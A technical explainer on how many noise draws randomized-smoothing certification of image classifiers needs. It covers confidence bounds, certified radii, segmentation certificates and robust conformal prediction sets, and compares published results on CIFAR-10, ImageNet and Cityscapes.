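With 100 or more draws, the law is accurate to within about seven percentage points, even though it uses no information about the model. The loss is also similar at all four noise levels, as the law predicts.

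The ImageNet figures fit less well. With 1,000 draws, the three ImageNet classifiers keep only 70% to 82% of the radius listed for 10,000. The 70% is hard to believe, because even a photograph with a unanimous vote keeps 77% (2.46 sigma out of 3.20), and most others keep more. According to the text beside the table, the ImageNet comparison starts from 100,000 draws, and the numbers make sense if the last column holds results for 100,000 instead of 10,000.

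A hundredfold cut in draws reduces the radius more when the starting number is smaller. By the law, going from 100,000 draws to 1,000 loses about 16% of the average radius, while going from 10,000 to 100 loses about half. Seferis and colleagues also suggest profiling a classifier with 100 draws per input and extrapolating to larger n. This estimates the results of a full certification run with less computation, but the extrapolated radii are not certified.

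A second law limits the drop in certified accuracy. The standard error is largest when p_A is one half, so the photographs that drop out lie in a band of p_A values at most z/(2√n) wide. If p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, certified accuracy drops by at most z/√n, which is 10 percentage points at 1,000 draws and 3 at 10,000. For p_A values that cluster near 1, Seferis and colleagues proved in 2025 that approximately the same limit holds for the drop averaged over all thresholds between 0.5 and 1. The drops they measured stayed below this limit on average.

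### Where the scaling laws fail

Below about 30 draws, the first law predicts a negative radius, but the measured radius at 25 draws is still more than a fifth of its value at 10,000. The textbook bound approximates the Clopper-Pearson bound poorly at such small n, and the 2025 paper states that its approximation is not fully valid there.

The laws also fail for radii above the ceiling, which matters more to anyone who needs a specific radius. At a sigma of 0.5, 1,000 draws can certify a radius of at most 1.23. The 29% of ImageNet photographs that 100,000 draws certify to radius 1.5 therefore all lose that certificate with 1,000 draws, although the second law allows a loss of only 10 percentage points. This doesn't contradict the 2025 version, which limits only the average loss over thresholds and so allows a large loss at one radius.

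Both failures come from the first step of the derivation. With the textbook bound, the gap between p_A and its bound shrinks to zero as p_A approaches 1, but with the Clopper-Pearson bound it never falls below about 6.9/n. A user who needs a particular radius should therefore check the ceiling first, and use the scaling law only if the radius is well below it.

### Larger radii from the same draws

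CERTIFY uses the simpler radius formula, which needs a bound only on p_A. Cohen and colleagues justify this choice by noting that the votes for other labels usually go to a single label. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, bounded the runner-up's probability separately for a CIFAR-10 classifier at a sigma of 1.0. He split alpha between the two bounds and applied the full radius formula, which raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61 with the same number of draws. The simpler formula therefore reduces the average certified radius substantially, at least when the noise is strong and many photographs have a p_A below one half.

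Voráček also improved the Clopper-Pearson bound itself. With n draws there are only n + 1 possible vote counts, and so only n + 1 possible bounds. For most values of p_A, this makes the real chance of a bound above p_A smaller than the permitted alpha. The chance is zero if p_A is above alpha^(1/n), because no vote count gives a bound that high.

His randomised interval uses it. For each input, the program also picks a number W at random between 0 and 1, and takes as its bound the value p that solves

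P(more than k votes) + W × P(exactly k votes) = alpha

When W is 1, this is the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound, and any smaller W gives a higher bound. The chance that the bound is too high is now exactly alpha for every p_A. Voráček proved that no other valid interval rules out wrong values of p_A more often.

For a unanimous vote, the bound becomes (alpha/W)^(1/n), so the ceiling on the radius varies with W. At 100,000 draws, the ordinary bound gives every unanimous photograph a radius of 3.81 sigma. With the new bound, half of them get more than 3.84 sigma and about 2.4% reach 4 sigma. Once in a thousand times, W is smaller than alpha and the formula gives an infinite radius. A plot of certified accuracy therefore tapers off beyond the old ceiling instead of dropping to zero there.

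The gain is small. A typical photograph whose draws all agree gets the radius that 11% more draws would have given it. The radius depends partly on a random number, W, that is unrelated to the photograph. Picking W again whenever the radius is disappointing would invalidate the guarantee, so the program has to pick it once and keep it. Voráček's larger savings come from confidence sequences, which let sampling stop early.

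### What alpha means over many inputs

Because alpha applies to each input separately, an alpha of 0.001 allows an average of up to 10 false certificates over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, and up to 1,000 over a million inputs. In the sample of 500 ImageNet photographs that Cohen and colleagues certified, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5, but the chance of at least one could be as high as 39%.

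The actual number is probably lower with the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound because, as Voráček identified, much of the allowance goes unused. Most false certificates also overstate the radius only slightly, because the bound is just a little above the true p_A. Their label usually still matches the smoothed classifier's prediction.

Published certified accuracies normally include these possible errors. Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate" for this reason and derive a correction. If CERTIFY certifies a fraction q of m test inputs correctly to radius r, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy is at least

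(1 / (1 − alpha)) × (q − alpha − √(2 × alpha × (1 − alpha) × ln(1/ρ) / m) − ln(1/ρ) / (3m))

With 500 images and both alpha and ρ at 0.001, the correction lowers a reported certified accuracy of 49% to a guaranteed 48%. With 10,000 images, it is about a quarter of a percentage point. Cohen and colleagues plotted the reported and corrected curves for ImageNet, found that they almost overlapped, and left the correction out of their main results.

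Someone who relies on each certificate needs a stricter standard than someone who reports an average. To be 99.9% sure that all 10,000 certificates are true, the user can run CERTIFY with alpha divided by 10,000, which makes it one in ten million. At 100,000 draws, this lowers the ceiling from 3.81 sigma to 3.60, and restoring it takes about 2.3 times as many draws. Radii well below the ceiling shrink even less, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet changed little when they varied alpha.

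## Do full class scores need more draws than the top label alone?

Full class scores usually need more draws than the top label alone, often by a factor of twenty or more. With 1,000 classes and a failure probability of 0.001, about 111 draws are enough to identify the top label if it leads by 50 percentage points. Estimating every class's score takes about 2,900 draws for accuracy within 5 percentage points, and about 72,500 for accuracy within 1 point. Scores need more draws because every estimate has to be close to its true value, even when the order of the classes is obvious, while identifying the top label only requires the leading class to come out ahead.

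### Both numbers from one inequality

Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of n independent values between 0 and 1. The chance that this average misses its true mean by t or more in a given direction is at most

exp(−2 × n × t²)

For values that span a range of 2 instead of 1, the bound is exp(−n × t²/2).

Suppose that penguin's true probability is larger than that of any other label by at least Δ. To compare penguin with chihuahua, count +1 for each penguin vote, −1 for each chihuahua vote and 0 for any other vote. The true mean of these values is at least Δ, and chihuahua catches up only if their average falls to zero or below. The chance of that is at most exp(−nΔ²/2). With K classes there are K − 1 rivals, and the chance that at least one of them catches up is no more than the sum of their separate chances, a step known as the union bound. Setting the sum equal to alpha gives

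n = 2 × ln((K − 1) / alpha) / Δ²

For 1,000 classes and a gap of 0.5, n is 111.

For scores, let ε be the largest error that the user accepts in any class. The share of votes for one class can be too high or too low, so its chance of missing by ε or more is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). Adding this up over K classes gives

n = ln(2K / alpha) / (2ε²)

which is about 2,900 for an ε of 0.05 and 72,500 for an ε of 0.01. At the 1.1 milliseconds per draw that Cohen and colleagues measured on ImageNet, naming the label would take 0.12 seconds and the two sets of scores 3.2 and 80 seconds.

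Extra draws also improve the guarantee for the top label much faster than the guarantee for the full class scores. Going from 111 draws to 222 lowers the upper limit on the chance of a wrong label from one in a thousand to about one in a billion, but lowers the upper limit on the error of the scores only from 0.26 to 0.18. The chance of a mistake falls exponentially for any task that involves deciding whether a probability is above or below a threshold. In Voráček's example, the true probability is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, and 1,000 draws give the wrong side about twice in a billion tries.

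Hoeffding's inequality often overestimates the number of draws needed because it covers the worst case. If the only labels are penguin at 75% and chihuahua at 25%, an exact binomial calculation gives 33 draws as enough for the right label to lead, with a failure probability of 0.001. In the same example, estimating penguin's probability takes about 810 draws for an error of 0.05 and 20,000 for an error of 0.01. These counts are all lower than Hoeffding's, but estimating the scores still takes about 25 to 600 times as many draws as finding the top label.

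When the top two scores are close, finding the top label takes about as many draws as estimating all the scores. With a gap of 0.02, the formula gives 69,000 draws for the label, nearly as many as for scores accurate to 0.01. Estimating every score to within half the gap takes about as many draws as finding the label. The gap, and therefore the precision needed for the label, depends on the photograph, whereas the user chooses how precise the scores must be.

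### How the number of classes matters

Both formulas contain K only inside a logarithm. Each added class adds one more estimate that could fail, but a few more draws reduce the chance of failure for all classes.

The number of classes matters much more if the user needs the sum of the errors across all classes to be small, because a thousand tiny errors could add up to a large one. The user needs this when another program multiplies each score by a penalty, such as one for each possible misdiagnosis, and adds up the results.

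The worst case is a photograph whose votes are spread evenly. Each class then has probability 1/K and a typical error of about 1/√(Kn), and K such errors add up to about √(K/n). One draw can change the total by at most 2/n, so the total rarely strays far from its average. Allowing for alpha, the number of draws that keeps the total error below ε is

n = (√(K − 1) + √(2 × ln(1/alpha)))² / ε²

For large K this is roughly K/ε², so doubling the number of classes doubles the draws.

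| What the user wants (alpha = 0.001) | 10 classes | 1,000 classes | 1 million classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The label, with a gap of 0.5 | 73 | 111 | 166 |
| Every score within 0.05 | 2,000 | 2,900 | 4,300 |
| Every score within 0.01 | 49,500 | 72,500 | 107,000 |
| All errors together below 0.1 | 4,500 | 125,000 | 101 million |

With 1,000 equally likely classes and 1,000 draws, about 368 classes get no vote at all. The estimated probability for each of those classes is off by only 0.001, which is harmless if the user cares about the largest error. But the errors over all classes add up to about 0.74.

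Whether full class scores need more draws than the top label depends on how the errors in the scores are combined. *ℓp Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014) proves that the required number of draws does not depend on the number of classes if the total error is the square root of the sum of squared errors. If the total is instead the sum of absolute errors, *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) notes that no fixed number of draws is enough for every distribution when the number of classes is unlimited.

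Real photographs are usually far from the worst case. If penguin has 80% of the probability, chihuahua 15% and five other labels 1% each, about 160 draws bring the average total error down to 0.1 or less, even if the model has 1,000 classes. But a user can't know before making the draws that a photograph needs so few.

### What a narrow interval cost on CIFAR-10

Voráček measured how many draws it takes to estimate a single probability precisely. On 500 CIFAR-10 images at a sigma of 1.0, he kept drawing until a 99.9% confidence interval was narrower than a chosen width. He used two kinds of confidence sequence, which let the interval be checked after every draw without raising the failure probability.

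| Width of the interval | Average draws, union-bound method | Average draws, betting method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 21,513 | 20,918 |
| 0.02 | 49,198 | 47,215 |
| 0.01 | 197,628 | 199,771 |

Halving the width from 0.02 to 0.01 took about four times as many draws, as the square-root rule predicts. An interval of width 0.01 extends 0.005 to each side, so it is twice as precise as the scores within 0.01 above. Hoeffding's inequality gives 152,000 draws for this precision with one class and a fixed n, so the measured 200,000 is about what one would expect from a method that also allows constant checking. Horváth and colleagues' older scheme, which checks only at a few preset numbers of draws, needed 769,000, presumably because the interval was often narrow enough long before the next check.

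On the same network, deciding whether a given radius holds took only about 500 to 2,200 draws on average.

### Averaging scores instead of counting votes

So far a class's score has meant its share of the votes. A program can instead average the network's own scores, called soft scores, which lie between 0 and 1.

A soft score never has a higher variance than a vote with the same mean. If a soft score Z lies between 0 and 1 and has mean m, then Z² is at most Z, so the mean of Z² is at most m. The variance of Z is the mean of Z² minus m², so it is at most m(1 − m), which is the variance of a vote with probability m. The two variances are equal only if the soft score is always 0 or 1.

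Averaging soft scores can take far fewer draws than counting votes. If penguin's soft score averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its variance is 0.01, compared with 0.16 for a vote with probability 0.8. The average soft score then reaches the same typical error with a sixteenth of the draws. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case in which a soft score stays very close to one half and hardly varies, but turning it into a vote makes it a coin toss, with the largest variance possible.

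To benefit from this, the user needs a confidence bound that takes the variance into account. The Clopper-Pearson bound works only for votes, and Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance. Delattre and colleagues use the empirical Bernstein inequality, which estimates the variance from the draws themselves. With S for the sample variance, the true mean exceeds the following lower bound with probability at least 1 − alpha:

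average − √(2 × S × ln(2/alpha) / n) − 7 × ln(2/alpha) / (3 × (n − 1))

The first subtracted term shrinks as the variance falls. The last term, which does not depend on the variance, accounts for the risk that the draws missed some rare, very different scores. The table shows how far each bound lies below the average when alpha is 0.001.

| Draws (n) | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein, variance 0.01 | Empirical Bernstein, variance 0.16 |
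| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.335 |
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.030 | 0.067 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.0057 | 0.017 |
| 100,000 | 0.0059 | 0.0014 | 0.0051 |

At 100 draws, empirical Bernstein gives a looser bound than Hoeffding in both cases because of its last term. With 1,000 or more draws and a low variance, its bound is clearly tighter. At a variance of 0.01, a bound 0.01 below the average takes about 4,300 draws with empirical Bernstein and 34,500 with Hoeffding.

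Votes remain the better choice for very large radii. If every draw gives penguin a score of 1, the empirical Bernstein bound on the scores is about 17.7/n below 1, while the Clopper-Pearson bound on the votes is only 6.9/n below 1. At 10,000 draws, the largest radius that can be certified is therefore about 2.92 sigma with scores, compared with 3.20 sigma with votes.

Delattre and colleagues also explain why some classifiers have low variance. If a soft score can change by at most L per unit of distance in the input, its variance under the noise is at most sigma² × L², so a base classifier whose output changes slowly needs fewer draws. However, this limit is too loose to predict the number of draws well. In a later paper, they estimated an L of 4.8 for a network whose output was designed to change slowly. At a sigma of 0.12, the limit is then 0.33, which is above 0.25, the highest variance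 possible for a score between 0 and 1. The actual variance may be far lower, since L describes the steepest change rather than the typical one, so it is better to measure the variance directly.

### A different smoothed classifier

The radius formula still holds when average soft scores replace p_A and p_B, but the certified radius then applies to the label with the highest average score, which may not be the label with the most votes.

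A network might give penguin 0.55 and chihuahua 0.45 in 60% of draws, and penguin 0.05 and chihuahua 0.95 in the other 40%. Penguin would then win the vote by 60 to 40, but chihuahua would have the higher average score, 0.65 to 0.35. In *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier work for treating averaged votes and averaged scores as broadly interchangeable. They point out that the 2018 certificate of Li and colleagues, for example, applies only to votes.

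Soft scores reduce the variance but can also shrink the top label's lead, so whether they give a larger radius than votes depends on the photograph. If the network gives penguin 0.51 and chihuahua 0.49 on every draw, the vote is unanimous, and 100,000 draws certify a radius of 3.81 sigma. The average soft score of 0.51 gives a radius of at most 0.025 sigma, however many draws the user makes.

Delattre and colleagues therefore choose a scoring method separately for each photograph. Their program makes a first batch of draws and tries three ways of turning the network's raw outputs into scores. One gives the top class a full vote. Softmax, the usual conversion, gives every class a positive score, while sparsemax sets small scores to exactly zero. The program also tries 50 settings that make the scores more or less extreme. It picks the combination that gives the largest radius and uses it for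 certification on a fresh batch.

They compared this with votes and Clopper-Pearson bounds on a strong base classifier that first removes the noise with a diffusion model. Both methods used the same number of draws, and the gains were modest. On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 draws, certified accuracy rose from 58.3% to 60.2% at radius 0.5 and from 29.9% to 32.4% at radius 1.0. On ImageNet, with 10,000 draws, it rose from 51.6% to 53.9% at radius 1.0 but stayed at 36.0% at radius 1.5. The time per image was almost the same on CIFAR-10 and grew from 6.5 to 7.0 seconds on ImageNet.

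Choosing the conversion for each photograph also weakens the certificate's guarantee, which covers only the smoothed classifier that uses the conversion chosen for the clean photograph. If the program runs again on an attacker's version, it may choose a different conversion and return a different label despite the certificate.

### Certifying the confidence itself

A user may also want a guarantee that the average score stays above a level such as 0.5 under attack. Kumar and colleagues certified this in two ways, using 100,000 draws and an alpha of 0.001.

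The simpler method computes a Hoeffding bound on the average score and then assumes the worst case. In that case, the network gives the class "penguin" a score of 1 on one side of a flat border and 0 on the other, so the average changes quickly as the noise cloud shifts.

The stronger method uses the whole distribution of penguin's score. It measures the share of draws that score above 0.1, above 0.2 and so on, using levels chosen to suit the scores. An attack can reduce each share only at a limited rate, so the reduced shares together give a lower limit on the average score. If every draw gives penguin a score of 0.55, the draws are evidence against a border where the score jumps from 0 to 1.

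Estimating the share of draws at or below every score level takes hardly any more draws than estimating the average score alone. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality bounds the errors of all the shares at once, however many levels there are. *Learning Sums of Independent Random Variables with Sparse Collective Support* (2018) calls this kind of learning "relatively easy" because the number of draws depends only on the error and the failure probability. At 100,000 draws, the inequality puts every share within 0.0062 of its true value, while Hoeffding's inequality puts the average within 0.0059.

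For a penguin image that scores 0.55 on every draw, at a sigma of 0.25, the simpler method guarantees an average above 0.5 only within a radius of 0.028. Using the whole distribution of scores extends the radius to 0.29. The number of draws still limits this radius, because the inequality's margin of error is 0.0062 whether all the draws or only half of them reach a given score. A Clopper-Pearson bound on the share of scores at or above 0.55, with that threshold fixed in advance, would extend the radius to about 0.62.

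Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a better estimate of the average would let the simpler method catch up. On CIFAR-10, they replaced its Hoeffding bound with the measured average, which is higher than any valid lower bound would be. The simpler method still certified fewer images in most cases. It therefore does worse mostly because it ignores information, which extra draws would not fix. Neither method checks whether the network's confidence is justified, so a score of 0.9 for a wrong label can be certified too.

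### Bounding the runner-up

A radius can also make use of two probabilities, which is a middle course between one probability and a full set of scores. CERTIFY bounds only p_A and sets p_B to 1 − p_A, an estimate that *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) calls conservative. With a separate upper bound on p_B, the full formula adds

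(sigma / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(1 − p_B) − Φ⁻¹(p_A))

to the radius, before any allowance for sampling error. The addition is zero if two labels share all the votes, and it tends to be larger at high noise, where the votes spread over more labels.

Delattre and colleagues report this trend on ImageNet with 10,000 draws. The two formulas agreed at a sigma of 0.25, but the simpler one lost more than half the radius at 0.5 and certified nothing at 0.6. The paper's absolute figures are doubtful, because it lists a radius of 5.89 at a sigma of 0.25, about seven times the largest that 10,000 draws can certify.

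Using two bounds means dividing alpha between them, and researchers disagree about how. Voráček divides it in two. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) call this an error and argue that alpha must be divided by the number of classes, because any class could turn out to be the leader or the runner-up.

Their objection applies if the same draws also pick the leader, which biases the leader's count. If separate draws pick the leader, as in CERTIFY, dividing alpha in two is enough. The true runner-up is then one fixed label, and an upper bound computed from its votes fails with probability at most alpha/2. The true runner-up is unknown, so the program uses the rival with the most votes. That rival has at least as many votes as the true runner-up, so using it can only raise the upper bound, which is safer.

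The table shows the loss from each division at 10,000 draws, for a unanimous vote and for a photograph where the leading class gets 45% of the votes, the runner-up gets 10% and the rest are scattered among other classes.

| Bounds and division of alpha | Radius, unanimous vote | Radius, 45% against 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p_A only, no division | 3.20 sigma | none |
| Both, alpha divided by 2 | 3.17 sigma | 0.53 sigma |
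| Both, alpha divided by 5 | 3.14 sigma | 0.53 sigma |
| Both, alpha divided by 1,000 | 2.99 sigma | 0.51 sigma |

Keeping the interval for p_A at the same width takes only about 13% more draws when alpha is halved, and about 2.4 times as many when alpha is divided by 1,000.

To avoid dividing by 1,000, Delattre and colleagues group the classes. The first 100 draws identify a leader and a runner-up, and all other labels go into one group. While that group has more votes than the runner-up, the program keeps moving its most common label into a separate group. It then makes 10,000 fresh draws, computes an upper bound for each group and uses the highest as the bound on p_B. A group's bound also covers each label in it, because no label can be more probable than its group. On ImageNet the method usually ended with three to five groups, including the leader.

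In their tests, the simpler formula did better at low noise, and dividing alpha among all the classes did better at high noise. Grouping came close to the better of the two each time and sometimes beat both, without extra draws. But their program already picks the leader from separate draws, so it could skip the grouping and divide alpha in two, which would give bounds at least as tight.

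## What if the answer is a set of labels or a label for every pixel?

Certifying a label for every pixel of a two-megapixel photograph takes at least three times as many draws as certifying a single label to the same radius. Producing a set of labels that probably contains the true one can take thousands of draws if the robustness guarantee must hold for each photograph, or just one if it must hold only on average.

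### One batch of draws for every pixel

A segmentation network gives each pixel its own label, such as road, car or pedestrian. Each run on a noisy copy of the photograph gives one vote for every pixel, so n runs give n votes per pixel. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) turns these votes into a certificate.

Two simpler methods fail. The first treats the whole map of labels as a single label and looks for the most common map. If 100 independent pixels each keep their usual label in 99% of draws, the complete usual map appears in only 37% of draws, too few for a certificate. The second certifies each pixel separately and uses the smallest radius for the whole photograph. If one pixel on the border between a car and the road changes label in half of the draws, the whole photograph gets no certificate.

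Fischer and his co-authors abstain on such pixels and certify the rest. The user chooses a threshold, tau, of at least one half, and their procedure, SegCertify, does the following:

1. It makes a few draws (10 in the photograph experiments) and picks the most common label at each pixel.
2. It makes n fresh draws and counts the votes for the picked labels.
3. For each pixel, it computes the chance of getting at least that many votes if the label's true probability were only tau. This is the pixel's p-value.
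4. It returns the labels of the pixels whose p-values are small enough, after a correction for the number of tests, and abstains on the others.

All returned labels share the radius sigma × Φ⁻¹(tau), which is 0.34 for a sigma of 0.5 and a tau of 0.75. The probability that at least one of them lacks a valid certificate is at most alpha.

According to the published theorem, SegCertify's ideal version returns the same labels for any attack inside the radius. This is slightly too strong, because such an attack can make it abstain, as it can with PREDICT. The proof does show that no other label can become more likely than the certified one.

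### Correcting for two million tests

A photograph from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, has 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, or about 2.1 million. As when certifying many photographs, the user has to divide alpha among all the tests. The Bonferroni correction gives each pixel an equal share, about one in two billion for an alpha of 0.001. It doesn't assume that the tests are independent, which matters because all pixels share the same draws.

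The smallest p-value that a pixel can have is tau to the power n, for a unanimous vote. To certify any pixel at all, n must therefore be at least

ln(N / alpha) / ln(1 / tau)

| tau | Radius | Fewest draws, one label | Fewest draws, 2.1 million pixels | The same, with up to 1% of pixels wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.67 sigma | 25 | 75 | 41 |
| 0.95 | 1.64 sigma | 135 | 419 | 225 |
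| 0.99 | 2.33 sigma | 688 | 2,136 | 1,146 |

Two million tests only triple the minimum number of draws because N is inside a logarithm. The experiments used 100 draws for a tau of 0.75 and 500 for 0.95, not far above the minimum. With 300 draws, certified accuracy fell gradually up to a tau of 0.92 and then collapsed. The formula gives a limit of 0.931 for 300 draws.

The correction also makes the test stricter for a given number of draws. With 100 draws and a tau of 0.75, a single label needs 89 votes, while a pixel in a Cityscapes photograph needs 98.

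SegCertify normally uses the Holm correction, which is slightly more lenient. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with alpha/N, the next with alpha/(N − 1) and so on, until one fails. To see why this is safe, suppose m pixels have true probabilities of tau or less. When the procedure reaches the first of them, at least m tests remain, so the limit is at most alpha/m. The chance that any of the m pixels has a p-value below alpha/m is at most alpha.

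In the example above, once 77% of the pixels have passed, 97 votes are enough instead of 98. The measured gain on Cityscapes was also small. Holm certified up to 0.3 percentage points more pixels than Bonferroni in most settings, and 1.7 points more in one.

Tolerating false certificates on a small share of pixels saves more runs. If each pixel is tested at a level of 0.00001, the average number of false certificates is at most 21. The chance of 21,000 or more, which is 1% of the photograph, is therefore at most 0.001. The last column of the table uses this weaker guarantee. In simulations with a million pixels, Fischer and colleagues found that allowing even one error greatly increased the share of pixels they could certify.

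### Results on street scenes

The table shows averages for 100 Cityscapes photographs on one RTX 2080 Ti card. The network processed copies reduced to a quarter of their original height and width, but the tests covered every pixel of the full-size photographs.

| Draws (n) | tau | sigma | Radius | Pixels certified | Correct and certified | Seconds per photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
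| 100 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 93% | 84% | 70 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 87% | 82% | 71 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 89% | 83% | 229 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 80% | 77% | 230 |

A single run of the base classifier takes 0.37 seconds. It labels 87% of the pixels correctly, so abstaining loses few correct labels. Most abstentions fall on pixels that the network gets wrong or that belong to classes outside the evaluation.

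Doubling sigma doubled the radius without extra draws and lowered accuracy by only two percentage points at n = 100. The loss was small because shrinking the photograph averages out some of the noise. At full size, a sigma of 0.5 reduced accuracy to 34%.

Computing p-values took about 30 of the 70 seconds, which seems avoidable. With 100 draws there are only 101 possible vote counts, so a program could compute the p-value for each count once and then look it up whenever that count recurs.

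Other data need more draws. For three-dimensional shapes made of 2,048 points, 1,000 draws took 54 seconds and certified 84% of the points at a tau of 0.75. At a tau of 0.99, 10,000 draws took 497 seconds and certified only 40%. Noise can move a point from one part of an object to another, which changes its correct label, so its votes stay split even with more draws. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies the same kind of certificate to maps of the pixels that influenced a label.

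### Sets of labels

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one. The user runs the network on a few hundred labelled photographs, called the calibration set, and records its score for each photograph's true label. The user then finds a threshold, q, that about 90% of these scores reach. For a new photograph, the program returns every label whose score is at least q, perhaps both penguin and chihuahua. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the calibration set, the returned set contains its true label with a probability of at least 90%. This probability, called the coverage, is an average over photographs, so it can be lower for difficult ones. A less accurate network still reaches 90% coverage, but it returns larger sets.

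An attacker can break the guarantee by lowering the true label's score. RSCP, a method from Gendler and colleagues, addresses this by averaging each score over the noise. As with class probabilities, Φ⁻¹ of an averaged score can fall by at most r/sigma under an attack of length r, so RSCP lowers the threshold from q to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/sigma). For q = 0.30, sigma = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the new threshold is 0.15.

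This reasoning needs the exact averages, but RSCP estimated them from draws without allowing for the sampling error. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) showed that this made RSCP's guarantee invalid. Bounding every calibration score separately is difficult. With 10,000 calibration photographs and 99.9% confidence in each bound, the chance that all the bounds hold would be about 0.005% if the errors were independent.

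Their corrected method, RSCP+, treats the average over n draws as the score itself. Calibration then needs no error bounds, because conformal prediction also works with random scores. Only the new photograph needs them, once for its clean version and once for its attacked version. With b for Hoeffding's margin of error, the program returns a label if

score + b ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q − b) − r/sigma)

With 256 draws and a failure probability of 0.001 per bound, b is 0.116. When r is half of sigma, as in their tests, any q below about 0.36 admits every label, even those with a score of zero. With 10,000 draws, this happens only when q is below about 0.08, so accurate scores need many draws here too.

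Yan and colleagues tested RSCP+ with 256 draws, and with ordinary scores it returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10 and all 1,000 on ImageNet. They then rescaled the scores so that fewer labels lie just below the threshold. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.125 and a target coverage of 90%, the average set shrank to 2.29 labels with 256 draws, 1.95 with 1,024 and 1.82 with 4,096. On ImageNet, the best version returned 59 labels.

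### Replacing scores with votes

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) introduced a method called CAS, which uses the whole distribution of a label's score under the noise, not just its average. Its prediction sets still grow quickly as the number of draws falls below about 2,000. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced the number of draws needed to about 150 with a method called BinCP.

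BinCP turns each score into a yes-or-no vote on whether the score reaches a cut-off. A label enters the set if at least 60% of its votes are yes, and calibration sets the cut-off so that about 90% of true labels qualify. If sigma is 0.5 and r is 0.25, an attack can reduce a 60% share to no less than 40%, by the same formula as for RSCP's threshold. BinCP computes this lower limit once for all photographs and labels, whereas CAS needs a separate calculation for at least each calibration photograph.

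BinCP needs fewer draws mainly because it counts votes, so it can use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is tighter than the bounds for soft scores when there are few draws. In one simulation, the Clopper-Pearson error with 100 draws was smaller than the Bernstein error with 250. BinCP still has to divide its failure probability among all calibration images and classes, so ImageNet, which has more classes, is harder than CIFAR-10.

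Even when both methods use 2,000 draws, BinCP returns smaller sets than CAS. On CIFAR-10, at a sigma of 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, BinCP returned 3.5 labels on average and CAS returned 7.8. Their coverage on clean photographs was 98.9% and 99.9%, respectively, well above the 90% target because both methods make their sets larger to maintain coverage under attack.

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) avoids draws by analysing the network's weights. But its CIFAR-10 prediction sets averaged about 4.5 labels at a radius of only 0.02, more than twice as many as Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's sets at that radius.

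### One draw per photograph

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) introduces RCP1, a method that needs only one draw per photograph, both in calibration and in prediction. RCP1 applies the smoothing theorem to the coverage rather than estimating each photograph's averaged score.

For a given photograph, let β be the probability, over its noise, that the set contains the true label. An attack of length r can lower β to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/sigma). RCP1 never learns β for any one photograph, but calibration guarantees its average. Because the formula is convex in β, the average coverage after an attack is at least what the formula gives for the average β. To keep 90% under attack, the user therefore calibrates for a clean coverage of

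Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + r/sigma)

For a sigma of 0.5 and a radius of 0.25, this is 96.3%. The measured clean coverage on CIFAR-10 was 96.6%.

The table compares average set sizes on CIFAR-10 at a sigma of 0.5 and a target of 90%. The last row comes from the separate experiments on BinCP.

| Method and draws | Radius 0.06 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RCP1, 1 draw | 2.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 10 |
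| BinCP, 50 draws | 4.5 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| BinCP, 100 draws | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 10 |
| BinCP, 150 draws | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| BinCP, 200 draws | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| BinCP, 2,000 draws | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |

One draw does about as well as 100 to 150 at moderate radii, but 2,000 draws give clearly smaller sets. At radius 0.75, RCP1 returns all ten labels because it would need clean coverage of 99.7%, and a calibration set of about 205 photographs can support at most 99.5%. A larger calibration set would probably help.

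On ImageNet, RCP1 returned sets of 34 labels on average at radius 0.25, and 43% of its sets had ten labels or fewer. With a large vision model on an H100 graphics card, RCP1 processed 5,000 photographs in under three minutes, while BinCP with 128 draws took almost six hours.

### Guarantees for each input and on average

Part of this saving comes from a weaker guarantee. SegCertify's certificate applies to one particular photograph and can be false only if the noise draws are unlucky. BinCP's 90% coverage is an average over photographs, but its robustness guarantee applies to each photograph. If the ordinary set for the clean photograph contains the true label, then so does the robust set for every attacked version within the radius, apart from sampling errors. Checking this requires an estimate for each photograph, which takes many draws.

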